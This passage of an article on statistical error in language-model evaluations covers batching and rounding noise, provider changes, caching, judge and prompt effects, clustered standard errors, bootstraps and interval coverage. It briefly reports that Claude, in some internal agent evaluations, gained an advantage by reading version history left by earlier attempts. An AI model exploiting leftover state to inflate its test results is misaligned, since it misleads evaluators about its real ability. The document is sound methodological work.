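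Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how rounding differences change a model's answers. They ran a half-billion-parameter model on each text alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed the most probable token at 62 of 32,640 steps, always where the top two tokens were almost tied. Rerunning each text alone changed nothing. But one changed token can alter everything after it, and about 54% of a small model's greedy outputs on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, differed between the two batch sizes.

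These differences can change a benchmark score substantially. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four models under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. At temperature zero, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the mathematics test AIME'24 had a standard deviation across the 12 setups of 9.15 points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by agents at tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs, even at temperature zero.

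A score can vary between runs even when the outputs within each run are uncorrelated. If each change of setup redraws every answer independently, the standard deviation of a score over n outputs can be as high as √(0.25/n), the value when every answer has a 50% chance of being correct. The table compares this limit with the measurements. The rows from Yuan and colleagues are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with 16-bit numbers.

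| Source and test | Outputs per score | Observed standard deviation (points) | Limit for independent outputs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME'24, temperature zero | 30 | 9.15 | 9.13 |
| Yuan and colleagues, MATH-500, temperature zero | 500 | 1.04 | 2.24 |
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME'24, 64 random outputs per problem | 1,920 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified, temperature zero | 500 | above 1.5 | 2.24 |

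The standard deviation of 9.15 points is large mainly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems. It is just over the limit for independent answers, which would be reached only if every problem were a toss-up. Since that is unlikely, the figure could hint at correlation. But a standard deviation estimated from 12 scores is uncertain by about a fifth, so independent changes could also explain it. The other rows lie below the limit, but this doesn't prove independence, because the true value for independent answers depends on how uncertain the model was about each question.

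The row with 64 random outputs per problem is more informative about a common shift, because averaging cannot remove a shift that all the outputs share. Across six setups, the four models' scores had standard deviations between 0.18 and 0.88 points, so changing the batch size and the number of processors probably did not shift accuracy by several points on this test. Rounding seems to have acted mostly like extra independent randomness, helping some answers and hurting others.

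### Changes at the provider

A provider can also make a change that shifts accuracy in one direction. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, point out that a company may replace a model with a new version under the same name without telling users. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users notice such changes. If the change comes partway through a run, the outputs before it form one group and the outputs after it another. If it comes between two runs, each run uses one version throughout, and the shift is a run effect.

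Infrastructure faults can also give outputs a shared hidden structure, without any deliberate update. In *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison quotes Anthropic's account of three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025. An intermittent fault links only the outputs it affects, and an evaluator outside the company has no label identifying them. Anthropic said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

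Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, looked for daily or weekly patterns in the performance of a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months and averaged each set of ten scores. They attributed about 20% of the variance in these averages to regular cycles, and suggested that providers may reduce computation when their servers are busy. If so, the scores of all answers collected in the same few hours would share an upward or downward shift.

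Tschisgale and Wulff's own figures make the cycles doubtful. The individual scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent scores would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068. The published results imply a variance of 0.0069. Real cycles of the reported size would have raised it to about 0.0080. Tschisgale and Wulff also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each at the 5% level, and described no correction for testing so many. About four should pass by chance, and six passed.

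A smaller shift could still be present. The variance of roughly 690 averages has a standard error of about 5%, so the study could have missed a shared shift with a standard deviation of nearly 3 points. The naive standard error for 1,000 answers collected in one afternoon would be only 0.8 points, so a correlation too weak for the study to detect convincingly could still make that error bar far too small.

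### Stored responses and shared environments

Evaluation software may cache each response and return it when the same request is repeated, which saves money when a crashed run is restarted. If the evaluator wanted five fresh outputs to a question, the cache can return five copies of one output. Those copies have a correlation of 1, while outputs to different questions are unaffected. A cache that persists between runs does more harm, because repeating the whole run returns the old score and the evaluation appears perfectly stable.

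When a model works as an agent, using tools such as a file system to complete a task, its attempts can share much more than stored text. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as causes of correlated failures, and recommends a clean environment for each attempt. A file left by one attempt can affect any later attempt that finds it. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. A shortage of memory affects attempts running at the same time on the same machine, or the entire run if every machine has the same limit. The guide does not estimate the correlations.

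Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* measured the effect of resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources (p < 0.01). Independent chance variation across tasks is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so this is better evidence of a common shift than any of the serving measurements.

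However, the 6 points are the difference between extremes, not a standard deviation between ordinary runs. A fixed resource allotment, like a fixed prompt, adds nothing to the score's variance. The shift becomes a run effect when the available resources change from run to run. Terminal-Bench's developers used Anthropic's method to reset the limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample time, processing power and memory, then chose limits that did not affect the final scores. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

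## How often the usual interval misses the true score in simulations

If the standard error is half as large as it should be, intervals will miss the true score too often, but you can't tell how often from the ratio alone. Researchers can count the misses in a simulation, where they choose the true score, but not in a real evaluation, where they don't know it.

### Simulating the batched run

The simulation reuses the batched example, with 1,000 outputs in 20 batches of 50, a true accuracy of 60%, and a correlation of 0.05 between outputs in the same batch. Each repetition has four steps.

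1. Draw an accuracy for each batch from a distribution with mean 60% and standard deviation 11 points. A beta distribution, which produces only values between 0 and 1, fits this description if its parameters are 11.4 and 7.6.
2. For each batch, draw 50 scores of 0 or 1, with the batch's accuracy as the chance of a 1.
3. Average the 1,000 scores and compute the 95% interval from s/√n, ignoring the batches as an unsuspecting evaluator would.
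4. Record whether the interval contains 60%.

The researcher repeats these steps thousands of times with new random numbers, and the share of intervals that contain the true score of 60% estimates the coverage. Suppose that one repetition gives 557 correct outputs. The score is 55.7% and the naive standard error is 1.57 points, so the interval runs from 52.6% to 58.8% and misses 60%. The true standard error is 2.9 points, so about one run in seven scores at least 4.3 points away from 60%, as this one does.

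A coverage c estimated from R independent repetitions has a standard error of √(c(1 − c)/R), which is about 0.7 percentage points for 1,000 repetitions when c is near 95%. *Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on simulation studies, gives an example in which 1,000 repetitions of a standard test produced an estimate of 95.2%, with a standard error of 0.68 points. A thousand repetitions are more than enough to distinguish a coverage of 71% from 95%, but too few to distinguish 94% from 95%.

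### Coverage from the ratio of standard errors

For large runs, a short calculation gives nearly the same answer as a simulation. The interval contains the true value whenever the score lies within 1.96 naive standard errors of it. If the score varies around the true value in an approximately normal way, then

coverage ≈ P(|Z| ≤ 1.96 × naive standard error / true standard error)

where Z is a standard normal variable. In the batched example the right-hand side of the inequality is 1.96 × 1.55/2.88, or about 1.06, and the coverage is 71%. The interval misses 29% of the time, nearly six times as often as its label promises. With 100 batches of 10 outputs the coverage would be 90%, and with 4 batches of 250 it would be 40%.

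Coverage falls slowly at first. A standard error that is 16% too small still gives 90% coverage, and one that is half the correct size gives 67%.

The table applies the formula to a run effect with a standard deviation of 2 points, again at 60% accuracy.

| Samples in the run | Half-width of the interval (points) | True standard error (points) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6 | 5.3 | 93% |
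| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.1 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 12% |

As a run grows, its interval misses the true score of 60% more often, because it narrows around 60% plus that run's own shift. With 100 samples, the interval is wide enough to allow for a shift of 2 points. With 10,000, it extends less than a point to each side, so it contains 60% only if the shift is small, which is true of a little over a third of runs. At any of these sizes, the interval still contains the model's accuracy under that run's particular conditions 95% of the time.

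When outputs come in batches, the effect of more data on coverage depends on whether the evaluator adds batches or enlarges them. Going from 1,000 outputs to 10,000 by adding batches of 50 leaves coverage at 71%, because the true and naive standard errors shrink by the same factor. Enlarging the original 20 batches to 500 outputs each lowers it to 30%. On real scores, Qiu found that coverage fell from 99% to 51% on GSM-Symbolic, and from 95% to 83% on SWE-bench Verified, as the same number of problems came from fewer sources.

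### Too few samples, or dependent ones

An interval can also miss too often when the samples are independent but few. Bowyer and colleagues measured how often this happens in simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true accuracies, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets per accuracy at each size. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

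Each group of 200 datasets shares the same true accuracy, so the datasets are not independent and the simple formula for simulation error does not apply. Bowyer and colleagues instead repeated the experiment five times with new seeds and estimated the standard error of their coverage figures at around 0.1 points or less.

Many of the misses come from models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If a model answers every question correctly, s is zero and the interval has no width, so it misses unless the true accuracy is exactly 100%. When true accuracies are spread evenly, every number of correct answers from 0 to n is equally likely, so the chance of a zero-width interval, from all correct or all wrong answers, is 2/(n + 1). That is 50% with 3 questions, 18% with 10 and 2% with 100. Coverage therefore varies widely around the 92.5% average. For 100 independent questions, it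 is about 95% at a true accuracy of 60%, but only about 87% at 98%.

The Wilson interval is a simple remedy for this error. It contains every accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate accuracy. It keeps some width even after a perfect score, and its coverage was close to the nominal level at all four sizes. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores to see how much their mean varies, did about as badly as the usual interval. After a perfect score, every resample is perfect too, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

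Bowyer and colleagues then generated questions in groups, such as several questions on one passage. Each group t has its own accuracy θₜ, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1 − θ), where θ is the overall accuracy to be estimated. A small d spreads the group accuracies widely, and the intraclass correlation is 1/(1 + d). Since d varied between datasets, following an exponential distribution with mean 1, the correlation averaged about 0.6, compared with 0.05 in the batched example. With a correlation this strong, even small groups lower the coverage considerably. At 0.6, groups of five have a design effect of 3.4, which reduces coverage to 71% however many groups there are.

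The Wilson interval was accurate for independent questions at every dataset size, so its failures on grouped questions were due to dependence. Intervals based on the clustered standard error also missed the true score too often in these small datasets, even though they allow for the groups. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups had the right coverage throughout.

The Bayesian method's correct average coverage was mathematically guaranteed in those simulations, because the method assumed the same distributions for θ and d that had generated the data. In further experiments, the true accuracies came from distributions other than the ones the method assumed. The method's coverage then generally stayed at or above that of the usual interval, which is a weaker result than correct average coverage.

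### Prompts and judges as run effects

When the target score covers other reasonable prompt wordings and judges, the ones chosen for a run act as run effects. Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework estimates the size of these effects.

Messing treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item (the question or text to be scored), an effect of the prompt wording, an effect of the judge, interactions between these, and a remainder that changes when the evaluator repeats an identical call. An interaction is an effect of a particular combination, such as one judge's unusual severity towards one item. Suppose the evaluator uses n items, v wordings and k judges, and repeats every combination a times. Leaving out temperature, which Messing also includes, and writing each effect's name for its variance, the variance of the score is

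Var(ȳ) = τ² + σ²/n

τ² = wording/v + judge/k + (wording × judge)/(vk)

σ² = item + (item × wording)/v + (item × judge)/k + remainder/(vka)

This is the run-effect formula with its parts named. If an evaluator uses one wording, one judge and one attempt per item, the naive standard error is based only on σ²/n and omits τ².

Messing estimates the parts by running every item several times with every combination of wording, judge and temperature, then fitting a statistical model to the results. One such experiment, in the April 2026 version of the study, used 200 MMLU questions, five wordings, three temperatures, three models and eight repeats, for a total of 72,000 calls. MMLU has an answer key and needs no judge, so the models under test replaced the judges as a factor in the analysis.

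Shifts due to wording, including those specific to one model, made up 2% of the variance of a single answer. Nearly all the rest of the variance is divided by 200 in the score, so for one model with one wording, the 2% contributes about four times as much to the variance of the score as everything else combined. The naive standard error is then about 56% too small by the formula above, and Messing reported 57%.

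A later version of the study dropped one of the five wordings, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and so led to many responses being cut off. Counting these responses as wrong would have raised the share of the score's variance due to wording to 70%. One faulty prompt can thus dominate the estimate of the wording component. That component describes only the prompts that a researcher considers equivalent, so its usefulness depends on whether they are a sensible set.

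The two applications in which the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, on safety and political ideology, both used judges. By the normal approximation, the usual interval contains the true score 64% of the time when the standard error is 53% too small, and 44% of the time when it is 70% too small. With 150 items, shifts common to the whole run need to make up only about 2% to 6% of the variance of a single rating to produce errors of this size.

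The largest judge effect in the safety data came from disagreements about particular items. In the April version, where three judges rated 141 items, these disagreements made up 44% of the variance. Using one judge instead of three would have roughly doubled the variance of the score. This makes the score less precise, but it doesn't make the naive interval miss more often, because the disagreements average out over many items and already widen the spread of one judge's ratings. Coverage falls when one judge is more lenient than another overall.

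More capable judges did not agree more. Messing gave 24 of the safety items to three panels of three judges. Disagreement about particular items made up 61% of the variance for the frontier panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), compared with 24% for the original, mostly weaker panel and 28% for a panel of open-weight models. Differences in overall leniency were also largest in the frontier panel, at 4.0% of the variance compared with 0.1% and 0.3%. But the 4.0% is weak evidence, because with only 24 items, that much disagreement about particular items would by itself make the judges' averages differ by nearly 2% of the variance.

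### Falling coverage in Messing's simulations

In the April version, Messing simulated evaluations with 20 to 2,000 items, with 1,000 repetitions at each size. The naive evaluator picked one wording, one judge and one temperature at random and used s/√n as the standard error. The resulting interval contained the true score 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Putting Messing's variances into the run-effect formula gives 48% and 5%, so the simple approximation accounts for almost all of the drop.

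The simulation also added the missing factors back in stages. An interval based on three wordings, with a term for the variance between them, contained the true score about 52% of the time. Adding three judges raised this coverage to about 84%, and also adding three temperatures brought it to the nominal 95%.

The 5% illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for any real evaluation, because Messing rescaled the effects of wording, judge and temperature to similar sizes so that each would be visible. The program also gave the corrected intervals an advantage. When the statistical model took more than 30 seconds to fit, it substituted a standard error computed from the true variances, which no real evaluator knows.

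Coverage declined less in a simulation with real judgments. Messing drew samples from 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, each scored by three judge models under five wordings. Intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but only 78% with 2,000. If each match scores 0 or 1 and the draws are independent, 78% coverage implies that the choice of judge and wording shifts the score with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With 100 matches, a shift of that size would give 94% coverage, which is consistent with the simulation.

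On MMLU, the naive interval came close to its nominal level, with coverage of 91% and 93% at the two smallest budgets. Messing attributes the shortfall to the choice of wording. With 1,000 repetitions, simulation error alone cannot explain the shortfall, at least for the 91%. But the smallest budgets also allow the fewest questions, and Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage with 100 questions and no dependence. Some of the shortfall on MMLU may therefore be small-sample error, which a better interval formula would fix without extra prompts.

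The same kind of shift arises for agents, where the evaluator must choose a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Messing analyzed 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models under six harnesses, and estimated that changing the harness shifts a model's score relative to the other models' scores with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. For a score of 60%, a shift of that size lowers the coverage of the naive interval over tasks only to about 90%, because the interval from 89 tasks is already wide. With 1,000 such tasks, the coverage would be 57%.

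### Whether the choice of judge belongs in the error bar

One objection is that an evaluator who will always use the same judge, as a leaderboard might, has no judge variance to include. On this view, the 78% on Chatbot Arena results from comparing one judge's interval with the average of three judges.

The objection is correct but incomplete. In Messing's own model, the judge is a fixed choice, while the items and wordings are random draws. The corrected interval for Chatbot Arena nevertheless includes variance for both new judges and new wordings, but the true value in the simulation was the average over the same three judges and five wordings that had supplied the data. Because the interval included variation that this target did not have, it covered the fixed-panel value 99% to 100% of the time. For that target, Messing recommends holding the judges and wordings fixed and resampling only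 the matches.

Most readers of a safety score want to know how often a model's answers are safe, not how often one particular judge approves of them. They treat the judge as a stand-in for any competent assessor. If an equally defensible judge would have given a score 5 points lower, the naive interval is too narrow for the claim these readers take from it. The purpose of the score also matters. Messing notes that a wording that raises every model's score by the same amount does not affect how the models rank, but it can affect whether a model exceeds a fixed safety threshold.

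Correcting the interval for judge variance can still leave it much too narrow if the panel is small. Judges are not random draws from any clear population, and three of them give little information about how much judges in general vary. Even if leniency followed a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three judges could easily be anywhere from a sixth of the true value to nearly twice it.

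Sometimes the average across judges is not a sensible target. In one ideology experiment in the April version, judges chose between two answers. Depending on the wording and temperature, Claude Haiku chose the first answer 5% to 15% of the time, GPT-4o 22% to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 55% to 71%. The overall average was 34%. Naive intervals contained this average 24% of the time, and intervals with the corrected standard error contained it only 31% of the time. Messing left this case out of the main comparison, reasoning that the average combined three incompatible answers and that the scoring method needed fixing rather than a wider interval.

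## Standard errors for samples with known groups

An evaluator who knows which samples belong together can use the run's data to estimate the covariances that the naive standard error leaves out. The *clustered standard error* groups samples by a label, such as the passage name for questions on one passage or the question number for repeated answers. It estimates the covariance within each group and assumes that the groups are independent.

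### The clustered formula and an example by hand

Miller adds one term to the naive variance:

SE² = s²/n + (1/n²) × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ)

The first term is the square of the naive standard error. The sum covers every ordered pair of different samples from the same group. Miller writes it as a triple sum, over the groups and then over both members of each pair. A pair adds to the sum when both scores lie on the same side of the run's mean and subtracts from it when they lie on opposite sides. If scores within a group are unrelated, these amounts roughly cancel and the result is close to the naive standard error.

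Suppose a model answers three questions on each of four passages and gets 6 of the 12 right. Every score is then 0.5 above or below the mean.

| Passage | Scores | Sum of pair products | Total deviation | Total deviation squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 2.25 |
| All | 6 of 12 | 2.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

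Passage A has three pairs, each with a product of 0.25, and counting them in both orders gives 1.5. In passage B, one pair agrees and two disagree, which gives 2 × (0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25), or −0.5. The totals for the four passages sum to 2, and dividing by 144 gives 0.0139. Adding the naive variance of (3/11)/12, or 0.0227, gives 0.0366. The clustered standard error is the square root of this, 0.191, or 19.1 points, compared with a naive standard error of 15.1 points.

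The formula allows the pattern of correlation to differ between groups. A common alternative is a mixed-effects model, which gives each group a separate random shift and so assumes the same correlation within every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this assumption is only an approximation when some passages have nearly redundant questions and others do not.

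Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into ten languages. The last column shows the result of applying the normal approximation from the previous section to Miller's ratios.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Naive standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio | Implied coverage of the naive interval |
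|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | 48% |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | 70% |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | 93% |

The ratios differ partly because DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three. The within-group correlation also differs. Calculated from the design effect, it is about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H, though the figures for DROP and RACE-H are rough because their passages have unequal numbers of questions. Miller concludes that the intervals in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension tests.

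*DiagnosticIQ*, a maintenance benchmark, has about 45 questions per rule. Accounting for these groups widens the 95% interval at 75% accuracy from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, so the benchmark cannot rank them.

### Resampling whole groups

The *cluster bootstrap* gives much the same answer without a variance formula. The evaluator draws G groups at random with replacement from the G groups in the run, keeps every sample in each group drawn, and averages the sample scores. In the example, one resample might contain passages A, A, C and D, for a score of 7/12, or 58%. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting scores as the ends of the 95% interval. Drawing individual samples instead of whole groups would again treat the samples as independent.

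For a plain average, the formula and the bootstrap give nearly the same interval. The job-search company Indeed compared them in 2026 on simulated evaluations with 200 inputs, five outputs per input and a true accuracy of 70%. The cluster bootstrap interval contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time and the formula-based interval 94.7%, with almost identical widths. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but Indeed prefers it because the same code also works for medians, costs and agreement statistics that have no convenient formula.

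### Repeated answers to one question

When a model answers each question several times, the question is the group. If every question has K answers, clustering by question is equivalent to averaging each question's K scores and treating each average as one observation, as Miller advises. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered standard errors for this purpose.

After drawing the questions, some evaluators also draw K answers with replacement within each one, which counts part of the answers' randomness twice. Let B be the variance between questions in the chance of success, and W the average variance of a single answer to a given question. The question averages already have variance B + W/K, and drawing the answers again adds (K − 1)/K × W/K.

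How much this double counting widens the intervals depends on the data, which explains why two sources recommend different procedures. In Indeed's simulation, B was only about 2.5% of the total variance. The formula predicts intervals 31% too wide in that case, which matches what Indeed measured. Coverage was 98.9%, and Indeed advises against the second draw. Zhou and colleagues use the second draw for their programming problems, where B is much larger than W/K. In their simulations, the second draw widened intervals by at most 5%, which roughly made up for the bootstrap's slightly narrow intervals with 99 problems. Coverage was 94.9% to 95.6% with the second draw, 93.5% to 94.8% without it, and 60% to 72% when all the answers were pooled as if they were independent.

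Indeed also tried taking the majority answer to each question. With five answers per question, the resulting interval never contained the true accuracy of 70% in 2,000 simulated evaluations. A majority vote is more accurate than a single answer when single answers are right 70% of the time, so the interval was centred on the accuracy of the vote rather than that of a single answer. This method would suit a product that also takes a majority vote.

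#### Copies of the same answer

The case against pooling is clearest when the repeated answers are identical. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) studies whether a cheaper version of a model, such as one that uses less precise numbers, has lost accuracy. It uses McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either version.

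Suppose the original wins 12 disagreements and the cheaper version wins 8. A fair coin lands heads 12 or more times in 20 tosses with probability 0.25, so this result is no evidence of a loss. Now suppose the evaluator runs both versions ten times at temperature zero and gets exactly the same answers every time. Pooling the runs turns 12 against 8 into 120 against 80, and the p-value drops to 0.003, even though the nine extra runs added no information. With 100 identical runs, the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁸. Kübler and colleagues note that it can become arbitrarily small in this way.

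Their remedy is to average each version's answers to each question, then take the difference between the two averages. A permutation test repeatedly flips the signs of these differences at random and counts how often the overall drop is at least as large as the observed one. Adding identical copies of the answers changes neither the averages nor the p-value.

Kübler and colleagues applied the test to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using 24 answers to each question on two benchmarks. Rerunning the model changed its score by 0.47 points, with no sign of a loss (p = 0.76). Cutting the model's context from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens lowered the score by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.00001, the smallest possible with the 100,000 sign patterns they drew.

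#### What more repetition can gain

Real repeated answers fall between identical copies and independent evidence. Writing σ² for the total variance B + W, and ρ for the correlation B/(B + W) between two answers to one question, the variance of a score over N questions is

Var(ȳ) = (σ²/N) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With unlimited answers, the variance cannot fall below ρ times its value at K = 1. Zhou and colleagues estimated ρ for 14 models with consistent settings. The estimates ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. For the median model, unlimited answers would narrow the interval by 14%, and five answers would narrow it by 11%. The most the interval could narrow for any of the models was 23%. With correct intervals, the order of 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models remained unresolved.

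More problems would help more, but a good problem with a reliable test costs more than another answer. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of answers per problem is

K* = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a problem)/(cost of an answer)]

At their typical values of ρ, collecting more than one answer per problem becomes worthwhile once a problem costs about three times as much as an answer, and five answers per problem are best when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much. Using slightly more or fewer answers than the best number barely changes the interval's width. A stronger reason to collect at least two answers per problem is that an interval for the fixed list of problems requires W, which we cannot separate from B with only one answer per problem.

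These limits apply to one set of problems at a temperature of 0.3. Repeated runs would be more useful at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. Indeed asked five models questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and estimated ρ for the difference between the two prompts. The estimates ranged from about 0 to 0.89. For Qwen 3 8B on mathematics, ρ was 0.02, and five runs shrank the interval to 46% of its single-run width. Five runs barely narrowed the interval for Gemma 3 12B, where ρ was 0.89.

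#### Checking that repeated runs are independent

An interval for a fixed list of problems also assumes that answers to the same problem are independent, given its difficulty. Zhou and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they compared pass rates across the five request labels. The gaps were at most 0.8 points under one prompt and 1.4 under the other, and Cochran's Q, a test that compares the labels within each problem, showed no significant difference (p = 0.90 and 0.56). Second, they checked whether answers with neighbouring labels agreed more often than other pairs on problems with mixed results. They agreed slightly less often, 49.7% against 51.9% (p = 0.09).

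Both checks are weak, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. All five requests for a problem went out in the same batch job, and the labels do not record the order in which the provider processed them, so the checks would miss a slow drift during the job. They would also miss a cache that returned one stored response five times, because that problem would look very easy or very hard. Across many problems, caching would push ρ towards 1. Only Qwen-Turbo came close to that value, which a model that gives nearly the same answer every time would also produce without caching. Zhou and colleagues suggest recording the time of each request or mixing the order of the runs.

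### Corrections for few groups

The clustered standard error is itself an estimate, and a poor one when there are few groups. Economists have studied this problem extensively because their data often come from a small number of states or schools. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that with few groups the usual tests may reject far too often and the coverage of confidence intervals may differ greatly from its nominal level.

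One reason the standard error comes out too small is that the formula measures each group's deviation from the run's own mean, which that group helped to set. This makes the deviations too small on average. The most common correction, CV1, squares each group's total deviation, adds up the squares, divides by n² and, for a plain average, multiplies the result by G/(G − 1). In the example with four passages, this gives a variance of 5/144 × 4/3 and a standard error of 21.5 points. Computing the standard error directly from the four passage averages (100%, 67%, 33% and 0%) gives the same figure.

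A second correction replaces 1.96 with a value from the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom, to allow for uncertainty in the standard error. With four groups that value is 3.18, and the interval becomes 50% plus or minus 68 points, so four passages provide almost no information about how the model does on passages in general.

Unequal groups cause a further problem. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a correction called CV3, based on the *jackknife*, in which the evaluator recomputes the score with each group left out in turn and measures how much it changes. For a plain average, CV3 and CV1 give the same result when the groups are equal in size, but they diverge when one group dominates. Suppose one batch has 525 outputs and 19 others have 25 each. CV1 measures each batch's deviation from the overall mean, and the large batch contributes more than half of the outputs in that mean.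 CV3 gives that batch's squared total four times as much weight as CV1 does. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) reports that CV3 tends to be more reliable than CV1, especially when groups differ greatly.

Another option is the *wild cluster bootstrap*, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend including in most regression analyses. To test a proposed value for the score, the evaluator subtracts it from every sample and flips the signs of whole groups at random. This resembles the permutation test of Kübler and colleagues, with groups in place of questions. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) combines it with the jackknife. Four groups still allow only 16 sign patterns, which form eight mirror-image pairs, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 1/8.

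A common rule of thumb is to have about 50 groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites it and adds that with 11 to 20 groups, a nominal 5% test gives a false positive 8% to 12% of the time. But 50 very unequal groups can give a less reliable standard error than 20 equal ones.

### Qiu's test on two benchmarks

Qiu measured how well these methods work on real scores as the number of groups falls. The 250 templates in GSM-Symbolic come from 100 original questions. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer each of 20 variants per template 64 times, then repeatedly drew evaluations of 100 problems with 16 answers per problem from these results. Qiu reduced the number of templates while keeping the number of problems and the mix of difficulty the same. The target was the score over the whole pool.

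| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage, naive interval | Coverage, cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

With 20 or more templates, the cluster bootstrap mostly corrects the underestimated standard error. With ten, it has only three or four templates to resample at each of the three difficulty levels, and its confidence intervals miss the true value three times as often as they should. Adding variants helps little because scores on variants of the same template are strongly correlated (ρ is about 0.74). Going from five variants per template to ten lowers the standard deviation of the mean score by only about 2%.

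On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time from the published results of 129 systems. Tasks from the same code repository have a much lower correlation, about 0.03 for the median system. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories.

The cluster bootstrap did badly with few repositories. Its coverage fell from 91% with eight repositories to 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With one repository, every draw returns the same 40 tasks, so the interval has no width. With two, a quarter of the draws contain only the lower-scoring repository and a quarter only the higher-scoring one, so the interval runs from one repository's score to the other's. It contains the target only when the two scores fall on opposite sides of it, which would happen about half the time by chance. The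 naive interval still covered the target 83% of the time with one repository, so clustering with too few groups can be worse than not clustering at all.

#### Borrowing the correlation from earlier data

If a run has too few groups to estimate ρ, the estimate can come from other data. For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu estimated ρ from a small pilot study of 15 original questions and tested it on evaluations drawn from the other 85. The correction multiplies the naive standard error by the square root of the design effect. With ten variants per template, this factor is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, which raises a naive standard error of 3.4 points to 9.4. The measured standard deviation was 9.2 points. Coverage on the draws with fewer than 100 templates rose to between 93% and 98%.

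For SWE-bench, ρ was estimated from ten earlier systems, and coverage for the other systems was 94% to 95%, even with a single repository. The single-repository result was partly luck. The correction widened the interval by a factor of 1.57, although the standard deviation had grown by a factor of only 1.16, and the extra width helped keep coverage high despite a bias of 3 to 4 points from drawing small repositories as often as large ones.

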